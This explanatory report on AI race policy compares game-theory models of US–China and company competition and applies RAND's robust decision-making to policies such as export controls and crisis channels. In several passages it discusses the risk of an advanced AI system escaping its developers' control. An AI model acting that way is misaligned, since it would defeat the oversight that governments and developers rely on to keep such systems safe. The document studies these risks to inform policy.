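# AI competition policies that hold up across different kinds of AI race

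## What it means for a policy to work in more than one kind of AI race

AI competition policy consists of the measures governments and companies take to influence the race to build and deploy advanced AI. Some measures hold a rival back, such as state restrictions on computer chip sales. Others aim to make the race less dangerous for everyone in it, such as hotlines between capitals or inspections to confirm that each side is keeping an agreement. The effect of a measure depends on the kind of race, and analysts disagree about which kind this is.

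Many in Washington see AI competition as a sprint. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, quotes him but argues that developers should make today's systems safe before they build stronger ones, even if that means going slower. That position treats AI as a shared danger, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China had both voiced concern about the risks. The race may also rest partly on a misunderstanding, if one side is racing only because it wrongly believes that the other would never stop. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* comes near this view by disputing the common belief that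 China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead if America slowed, although its argument depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones and hardly at all on Chinese intentions.

A government has to act before anyone settles which kind of race it is in. Speeding up AI development at home protects a valuable lead if the race is a sprint, but shortens the time left for safety research if the danger is shared. Waiting for analysts to agree is also a policy, and its results depend on the kind of race.

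### Who is competing, and how close they are

The competitors are the United States, China and perhaps a dozen companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the leading American developers. 80,000 Hours divides the Chinese developers into large technology groups (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese firms release their best models for anyone to download, which has made the models popular abroad but hard to earn money from. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Chinese firms are also short of compute, the chips and processing capacity needed to train and run AI. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much.

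Even so, the Chinese models are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average still looks about right in late 2026. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, and an Epoch comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

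Other accounts describe the gap as almost closed. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index declared it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. These numbers conflict less than they seem to with estimates of the gap in months, because they measure a difference in score rather than a delay in time. In a separate comparison of downloadable and closed models, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index, which corresponded to four months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores about 152 on that index, so 8 points is roughly 5 percent. A few percent can therefore amount to several months, and the percentage depends heavily on the scale. Tom's Hardware reports that in late November the best American model had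 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one had 47, though a recent change of method accounts for some of that difference.

Months are the better unit, but they can understate the American lead. Epoch dates models by public release, and American laboratories often keep their strongest models in-house for a while, so a ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the lead. The lead may also be growing. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting data-centre capacity to Chinese firms, and American developers are making distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, more difficult. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months if those defences hold.

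Sacks, 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk all accept that American AI models lead Chinese ones by roughly six months, but they disagree about what follows from that, so better measurement of the gap would not end the argument about the race. Sacks concludes that the US can't spare a month. 80,000 Hours concludes that any danger in the strongest American model will appear in a Chinese one about six months later. ChinaTalk treats the gap as partly a product of American speed, since followers have less to copy when the leader slows down.

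### Deep uncertainty and the payoff table

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND Corporation study, defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. People disagree about all three in the case of AI: whether a lead lasts (the model), how likely an advanced system is to escape its developers' control (a probability), and how much worse it would be to come second than to come first with an unsafe system (a value).

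The usual method of policy analysis, which works out the best action given a best estimate of the future, has trouble here. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) warned in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that when people disagree about the estimate, this method leads either to gridlock, because they argue over forecasts, or to overconfidence, because they adopt a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. They propose looking instead for a robust policy, which performs acceptably across many plausible models and futures, even if it is the best choice in none of them.

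A payoff table shows the difference. Its rows are policies, its columns are race structures (the features of a competition that determine what racing and restraint lead to), and each cell gives the value of the outcome. Suppose a government scores outcomes from 0 to 100 and considers three structures: a decisive-prize race, whose winner gains a large and lasting advantage; a shared-hazard race, in which pushing capability ahead of safety endangers everyone; and a misperceived race, driven by a false belief about the rival. The scores here are invented.

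| Policy | Decisive-prize race | Shared-hazard race | Misperceived race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Slow down alone | 15 | 80 | 90 |
| Keep pace and pay for safeguards | 65 | 55 | 65 |

The safeguards policy, in the bottom row, is never the best choice when the kind of race is known. If the probability of a decisive-prize race is p and the other two kinds are equally likely, the expected score is 20 + 70p for accelerating, 85 − 70p for slowing down, and 60 + 5p for the safeguards policy. Accelerating has the highest expected score if p is above about 0.62, slowing down if p is below one third, and the safeguards policy if p is in between.

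If one minister puts p at 0.7 and another puts it at 0.2, the first will want to accelerate (69 points) and the second to slow down (71 points). No experiment will settle their disagreement in time. By the first minister's estimate, the safeguards policy scores 5.5 points lower than accelerating, while slowing down scores 33 points lower. By the second minister's estimate, the safeguards policy scores 10 points lower than slowing down, while accelerating scores 37 points lower. Both can therefore accept the safeguards policy even though they disagree about the race, which is most of the practical appeal of robustness. They also no longer need the exact value of p, only whether it lies above 0.62 or below a third.

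The result depends on the scores. If the compromise scored 5 instead of 55 in the middle column, it would be a very bad bet for anyone who fears a shared hazard. Lempert and colleagues require a robust strategy to do reasonably well *compared with the alternatives*, so a robust policy can still end in disaster if every other policy would have ended in a worse one. Ranking the rows by worst outcome, by largest regret or by a minimum standard can also produce different winners.

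### The steps of robust decision-making

RAND's method, robust decision-making, is a procedure for filling in and examining such a table when it has far too many columns to write down. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) still presents it as a way to make better decisions without better predictions. One of its best-documented uses involved the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water utility in Southern California. Lempert and colleagues describe that case step by step.

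The people involved first frame the choice by listing their possible actions, the uncertainties outside their control, their measures of success, and the relationships among these. The utility's 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and it did not account for climate change. The uncertainties included future rainfall, the price of imported water and the utility's own ability to carry out its programme.

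Next, analysts run each policy through many futures. In the water case RAND used 200, each a different combination of assumptions. The 2003 study recommended using anything from hundreds to millions, as varied as possible, because including a few impossible futures harms the analysis less than leaving out one that matters. Analysts use the computer model to work out what would follow if a given set of assumptions were true, not to forecast.

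The utility then counted a future as a failure if the plan's total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate. About 120 of the 200 futures failed. A statistical search through the runs traced the failures to three conditions that did damage only in combination: at least 10 percent less precipitation, less of it soaking into the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imports than planners had expected. Managers can watch for these conditions, which makes the finding much more useful than a warning that the future is uncertain.

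The remaining steps are to compare trade-offs and to revise. RAND tested a version of the plan that checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and took corrective action if the gap grew too wide. The number of failures fell from about 120 to about 30. Carrying out every available improvement would have removed nearly all of them, but was the hardest option to implement. The managers chose an adaptive plan with more recycling and more storage for dry years. It failed in 25 futures, and the managers knew which ones. A revised plan can go back to the first step, and the process repeats until the people responsible are willing to stop.

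Adaptation played a similar role in the original RAND demonstration, which looked for policies that would combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. Lempert and colleagues rejected several candidates before settling on a strategy that set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted its measures every year to meet them, unless the cost rose too high. A group of colleagues then invented surprises to try to break it. The final product was a strategy and a description of the few futures in which it would not be good enough.

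A second case in the 2013 brief is more relevant to arguments about AI. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that after a large attack a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money at almost any share above zero. Like the official estimates, the claim that America cannot slow down because China will not depends on one assumption about how others will behave. The claim may be true, but its conclusion should be tested under other assumptions about China's behaviour.

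### What changes when the uncertainty is a rival

Governments and companies react to each other, unlike the rainfall in a water plan, so each cell of an AI payoff table has to include the rival's response. The 2003 demonstration took a global view and deliberately left out how one region's policy might change another's choices. ChinaTalk's reasoning shows how much this can matter. If copying, including distillation, is worth about six months of progress to Chinese developers, and American laboratories held each new model back for six months longer, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two might hardly move. An analyst who kept Chinese progress constant would have scored the same delay as a six-month loss for the American side.

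Adaptation is also less straightforward against a rival. A water agency loses nothing by announcing that it will change course when conditions change, but a state that says the same about an AI agreement may invite the other side to test it. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a reputation for inflexibility sometimes wins concessions. They also note that robustness suits decision-makers who worry about losses at least as much as they hope for gains. A leader who sees one fleeting chance to overturn the established order may prefer a gamble that pays off in only a few futures. A government or company that believes it is losing the AI race could reason this way, so a side that wants a robust policy has to allow for a rival that doesn't.

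Lempert and colleagues criticised ordinary scenario planning because any small set of stories about a complex future is ultimately arbitrary, and this criticism also applies to a table with a handful of race structures. Each column is more useful when treated as a family of futures whose assumptions can vary. Even two races of the same general type will differ in what the prize is worth, how fast rivals copy and how well each side can observe the other.

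### The five policies

Five proposals supply the rows. A government could adopt several of them together.

- **Verification research** develops the technical and human means of confirming that a party keeps to an AI agreement.
- **Crisis channels** give rivals a direct line, and rules for giving notice, so that they can ask about an alarming event before they respond to it.
- **Shared safety research** passes methods for making AI systems safer from one competitor to another.
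- **Compute transparency** obliges developers or states to disclose how much processing capacity they have and what capabilities they have built but not released.
- **Chip export controls** restrict a rival's access to the most advanced AI chips, both by sale and, increasingly, by rental through data centres in other countries.

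## Five ways the race could be structured

Most game-theory models of AI competition have two players, who each choose between racing and holding back. The models differ in what a player gains by winning, what can go wrong, and what a player loses by holding back alone. These differences produce five race structures. A government can't determine from the models which structure it is in, but it can learn from each one what would have to be true for holding back to be the better choice.

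### A decisive prize

The players in a decisive-prize race are usually states, and the prize is military and economic supremacy. A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI systems took over AI research, because the leader's systems would then improve faster than its rival's. The danger is that both sides skimp on safety to win the race.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave this idea its basic formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a research capability and chooses a level of safety precautions, from none to full. Precautions slow a team down. The first team to finish wins, and its level of precautions determines the chance of a disaster. The model also includes enmity, meaning how much each team minds a rival's victory. Teams that mind more give up more safety to win.

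In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build on this work to ask whether two states might each accept a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field) out of self-interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

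In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races or pauses. A state that wins safely scores 1, and a state that loses safely scores 1 − W, where the winner's advantage W runs from 0 (both states score the same) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose C. A C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that wins while pausing has no such risk. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. A state that races while its rival pauses has better odds than this formula gives.

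When two states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas make pausing the better choice once C reaches about 1.6 if the rival pauses, or about 8.9 if the rival races. The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 percent to 18 percent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12, since the rival will probably win by racing.

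Both states race when C is below 1.6, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, and both pause when C is above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony. Between these values is Trust, where each state does whatever it expects the other to do. A government could think catastrophe eight times as bad as victory is good (C = 8) and still race if it were sure its rival would.

If one state has a clear lead and would win 88 percent of the time at equal effort, it pauses once C passes about 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Between those values, the leader's restraint gives the follower an opening, a world the paper calls Subversion. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. For two evenly matched states with W = 0.7, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9.

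These results probably favour a moratorium more than they should. In the model, when two states pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence slowly and without risk. A real ban would remove the prize as well as the danger, which a state that expected to win would find harder to accept.

### A shared hazard

A shared-hazard race has no finish line. Each company or state in it profits from having better systems than its rivals, but the danger falls on all of them, whoever leads. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model such a race between two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

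Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a rate called the hazard and permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until the threshold catches up. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

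The simplest version has a constant hazard, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms are tied exactly at the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If both pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, and each unit of today's profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but may end at any time, and the same unit is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much when the first denominator is no larger than the second. The discount rate cancels, which leaves:

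λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing. If racing together makes profits grow at 20 percent a year (α − β = 0.2) and safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5), the firms gain from pacing once the hazard reaches 0.10 a year, which is about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster within a year. The threshold rises with profit growth, reaching about 0.35 if racing doubled profits every year.

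Firms may still race even when both would gain from slowing down together. A firm that is level with a racing rival does not lower the hazard by slowing down alone, because the rival then sets the frontier. Only a firm that is ahead can lower the hazard on its own, and it loses growth at the full rate α when it does, because its rival does not slow down too. Until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, it is therefore an equilibrium for both firms to always race, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

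Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs divide hazard rates into three regions. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.25. Below 0.10, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. From 0.10 to 0.25, both are equilibria. Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium but universal racing is not. If the hazard rises with the distance above safety, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

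Rivalry widens the middle region. With α = 1.0 and β = 0.8, the firms gain exactly as much from pacing together as before, but the second cutoff doubles to 0.50, so they can be trapped in a race at a much higher level of danger.

The threat of a race can sustain restraint in the middle region. Each firm paces as long as the other has done so, and races forever after a breach. The threat works best when firms can detect a breach quickly. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs.

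In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, pacing would eliminate the American lead of about six months, which its American supporters may not like. If safety is too far behind the frontier, the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

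The firms in the model also consider only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 0.09, just below the first cutoff in the example, both would race, and the chance of disaster within ten years would be 59 percent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about harm to others would agree to pace at lower levels of risk. Governments have more reason to care about that harm, so a race that suits two companies may be very bad for the states that host them.

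### A misperceived race

In a misperceived race, both sides would most prefer to hold back together, but at least one wrongly doubts that the other would do so. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

When both sides race in a stag hunt, the result looks from outside just like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race even if it knew the other was holding back. The table shows one side's payoffs in both games. The stag-hunt payoffs come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, and changing one of them produces the prisoner's dilemma.

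| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. In a stag hunt, a state can expect a payoff of 3q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so it should hold back if q is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can expect 1 + 3q from racing, which exceeds the 3q from holding back for any q. Reassuring a rival can therefore end a race that is a stag hunt, but it has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to change the payoffs.

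*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The model assumes that exactly one country will get there first. Each country chooses between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The paper finds that countries are more likely to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model also assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, which excludes most kinds of misperception.

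The stag hunt also appears in the models of the other structures. The Trust world of Roussel and colleagues and the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh each have one equilibrium in which everyone races and another in which everyone holds back. A race driven by a decisive prize or a shared hazard can therefore also be a misperceived race, if the stakes fall in the right range. A government can also make the opposite mistake and hold back because it takes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, which scores 0, the worst result in the table.

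### A fast-copy contest

In a fast-copy contest, rivals copy breakthroughs quickly, so adoption matters more than being first. The players include ordinary businesses and public services as well as AI developers. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American national security circles are wrongly preparing for a sprint to AGI that ends within a few years, and should prepare instead for "an AI diffusion marathon", in which the aim is to spread AI through the economy.

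When competitors can copy the leader, being first still earns money, but only until they catch up. The typical mistake in this kind of race is to spend so much on the frontier that adoption suffers. A country that slows its frontier work loses fairly little as long as it keeps using AI. Copying doesn't make the race safe, because dangerous capabilities spread along with useful ones.

RAND's argument isn't based on a formal model, but an older race model comes close to representing it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares a short race for an enormous prize with a very long one in which the earnings along the way matter more. In the long race, as in a fast-copy contest, finishing first matters little, although competitors in the model don't copy each other's technology.

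Developers in this model go through a series of rounds. In each round they either follow safety precautions, which require money and time, or ignore them and work s times as fast. A developer that ignores precautions in every round has a probability p of losing everything. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy is earning the most.

In the short race, two careful developers share the prize. Two careless developers also share it and finish s times sooner, but they lose it with probability p. If p is above 1 − 1/s, the group does better when everyone is careful. Care may still not spread, because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Imitation favours care only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

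A regulation that enforces safety helps when p is between 0.33 and 0.78, because developers would otherwise choose to be careless and all end up worse off. Above 0.78, they are careful anyway. Below 0.33, the regulation does harm because developers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. With more competitors, regulation helps over a wider range of p.

In a long race, by contrast, developers tend to be careful because they earn nothing from a round in which someone catches them ignoring precautions. When the risk is low, they can be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking and monitor less in part of this low-risk range. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore need opposite rules if they disagree about how long the race will last.

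*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour and the need for regulation both became less common in almost all conditions. The results hardly changed from the original model on an even grid, where each developer has the same number of competitors. A handful of well-connected companies dominate AI, so the industry may need less regulation than the original model suggests.

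These findings count only the developers' own payoffs. With p at 0.3, universal carelessness is the favoured outcome in the model, although three careless developers in ten would lose everything. That could be a good outcome if the worst result is a failed product, but it would be a terrible one if the worst result is a catastrophe for people who never entered the race. Han and colleagues also tested setbacks that affect all the competitors, and the short-race results held, but these tests still left out harm to outsiders.

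People may also respond to risk differently than the model assumes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which people played a two-player version with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In theory, players should open unsafely at 60 percent and safely at 90, but the planned comparison between those two levels found no clear difference. An exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to what the opponent had just done, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. If governments behave at all like this, a visible act of restraint by the other side may do more to slow a race than better estimates of the danger.

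### A race that invites sabotage

In a sabotage-prone race, the players are states that can attack a rival's AI programme. A state that falls behind may attack the leader's programme to gain time, and this could lead to war.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because the prospect of future punishment supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up and threaten both countries, such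 as misuse or a loss of control.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that the threat of sabotage could restrain states. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid it made for AI dominance, so none would try.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney takes the United States as the leader and estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will hold it back. He gets this by multiplying the probabilities of three conditions: China expects American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power (about 70 percent), Chinese sabotage delays American development by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). The numbers are one analyst's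 judgement, but they are useful for showing how many conditions have to hold.

Critics at RAND doubt the threat itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by a RAND author, argues that the threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure of this. The chips that train AI systems are currently in a few places, which makes them fairly easy to sabotage or destroy, though developers could respond by moving to hardened underground sites or spreading training across many locations.

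A second weakness is the lack of a clear red line. A country can approach superintelligence through a long series of slightly larger training runs, none of which obviously justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter, and that a rival could begin with cyberattacks and leave time to negotiate. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but it depends on the target seeing a cyberattack as a warning and not as the start of a war.

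If the leader shows restraint, its rival has no motive to attack, as long as the rival can see the restraint and believes it will last. But a state that refrains from sabotage relies on the leader's goodwill. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues, however, that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

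### What the evidence from 2026 supports

The evidence so far counts against a decisive prize. The American lead over China is still close to its average since 2023, so it has not compounded. But this is only weak evidence about a future in which AI systems do most of the research. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a five-year lead at today's pace.

Many people in the race describe a shared hazard. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace development. These statements are evidence of concern, but they don't establish how large the hazard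 is. Critics such as Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. Still, companies that ask for a collective slowdown while continuing to race are behaving as one would expect in the middle region of the model, where each prefers joint restraint but gains nothing by slowing down first.

The case for a misperceived race is harder to test, because it concerns what a rival would do in a situation that has not arisen. The American and Chinese governments have both voiced concern about AI risks, which fits a stag hunt but commits them to nothing. Roussel and colleagues cite an argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute's example is a superintelligence plan worth more than 53 billion dollars from the Chinese company Alibaba.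 The plan shows what one Chinese company intends while America is racing, but not what China would do if America stopped.

Fast copying has the strongest evidence behind it. Chinese developers have stayed close to the top American laboratories with a small fraction of their compute. Tighter American defences could slow the copying and might widen the gap to nine months, but that is still little time to turn a lead into lasting dominance unless research speeds up dramatically.

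Sabotage has the weakest support, since the case for it rests on models and on judgements such as Delaney's rather than a record of attacks. It belongs in the table because the outcome could be so bad.

Several of these structures may hold at once. Abraham and colleagues point to overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. American laboratories could share a hazard with one another while their government competes with China for a prize. Some structures also depend on others. A rival has little reason to sabotage a lead it expects to copy, but it may attack if it believes, even wrongly, that the prize is decisive. The same measure can then both help and harm. Very strong cybersecurity protects a decisive lead from theft, but Delaney notes that it would also make cyberattacks less effective, which could leave a frightened rival with missiles as its next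 option.

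## Published attempts to test AI strategies against several futures

Since late 2025, several American policy researchers have looked for AI strategies that would make sense in more than one future. RAND published two such papers, the magazine *Foreign Affairs* ran an essay, and the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) produced a list of 23 recommendations. The researchers reasoned through a small number of futures, or of national aims, and judged which measures would still be worth taking, whereas RAND's work on the Californian water plan used hundreds of model runs. Their lists overlap, partly because the shared items are so broad.

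### Eight possible worlds

The *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most systematic of these attempts. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions and allow two answers to each. Will AI lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long period, strong at some tasks and weak at others? Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or hard? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American advances and sell them cheaply? The answers combine into eight possible worlds, each with its own strategy.

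| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Suggested American strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a crash programme to get there first, and explore mutual restraint |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and pace development so that safety keeps up |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
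| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily and get AI into wide use early |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

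World One is a decisive-prize race and World Seven is a fast-copy contest. A misperceived race could arise in any of the four worlds where China isn't racing, if Washington believed that it was. A shared-hazard race is harder to place because none of the three questions is about danger. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control in the superintelligence worlds, but they suggest waiting until superintelligence is clearly within reach to ask whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. That seems too late, because in World One they consider both a crash programme and an agreement with China to hold back, and the choice between those depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

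Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and hedge against the worlds where the United States has the most to lose, even if improbable. They would judge each policy by whether it works in several worlds, whether the government could reverse it, and how much damage it would do if the base case were wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for every world, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds had changed, such as rivals reproducing new capabilities faster than before.

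The hedge probably matters more than the base case. Someone who is 70 percent sure of each of three independent answers should be only about 34 percent sure (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that all three are right. The answers are not really independent, however, because the same Chinese lag is harder to make up if AI systems are speeding up research.

Whether China races also depends on what the United States does. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in World Two, China would start racing "overnight". An American crash programme could prompt China to race much earlier, turning World Two into World One. They accept that policy can shape which future arrives, "at least on the margins", but changing which future arrives could be the main effect of a policy as large as a crash programme.

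They also name some priorities that they think hold in most of the eight worlds: computing power, robotics and advanced manufacturing, a scientific base with enough talent and energy, risk management, the spread of American AI abroad, and cooperation with allies. This list comes before their descriptions of the worlds, which support it less well than one might expect. In World Seven, the government should push American systems abroad quickly and perhaps let anyone use safe versions of them. In World Two, it should offer secure access to allies and partners while preventing uncontrolled spread. Spreading American AI is a priority in both worlds, but an official would receive nearly opposite instructions. An open release is also very hard to reverse. If Washington encouraged one because it believed it was in World Seven, and then found that superintelligence was possible after all, it could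 not recall the models.

### Several aims instead of several worlds

Sullivan and Feldman vary the facts about the world but keep one definition of success. RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) instead surveys existing AI strategy documents, identifies the main difficulties in writing a national strategy, and sets out six archetypal strategies. A ChatGPT-written summary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, lists their aims as leadership in AI technology, rapid adoption at home, a central place in the world's AI infrastructure, domestic safety, shared benefits for Americans, and shared benefits for the world.

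Mazarr and Agachi conclude with several "no-regret" steps, which they offer as the foundations of a full strategy. The label suggests that a government could take these steps before choosing among the six strategies. This is useful because people who agree about the facts can still disagree about their aims. However, a step that serves all six aims may still fail in some futures. Rapid adoption at home could contribute to several of the aims, but in World One it might draw chips and engineers away from the frontier at the worst possible time. Neither work assesses how each of the six strategies would perform in each of the eight worlds, which would mean examining 48 combinations but would address disagreements about both facts and aims.

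### Avoiding disaster whatever happens

A second RAND paper recommends a single strategy for any course AI might take. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry that states will race recklessly because they believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage. Under their "Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

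The model is the Cold War, when forces that could survive a surprise attack removed much of the incentive to attack first. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, says that the RAND paper also proposes a new agency to speed up countermeasures and a new intelligence centre to monitor rivals' AI. The critique also says that Frelinger and Mueller reject preventive attacks on AI infrastructure because these could start a catastrophic war.

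Rideout is best suited to a race in which sabotage is likely, because a resilient AI industry is a less tempting target. Its effect on a misperceived race is less certain. According to the anonymous critique, Beijing could interpret the hardening of American data centres as preparation for a breakout, which would confirm the fears that Rideout is meant to calm.

Rideout is weakest in a decisive-prize race. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, a country could survive the transition and still be permanently behind. A post on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page argues that nuclear strategists had time to adapt and that states facing AGI will not. Frelinger and Mueller could reply that they promise to avoid disaster and preserve options, and that a sprint doesn't guarantee victory either. This is reasonable, but it makes Rideout robust only for a government that can accept the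 risk of coming second.

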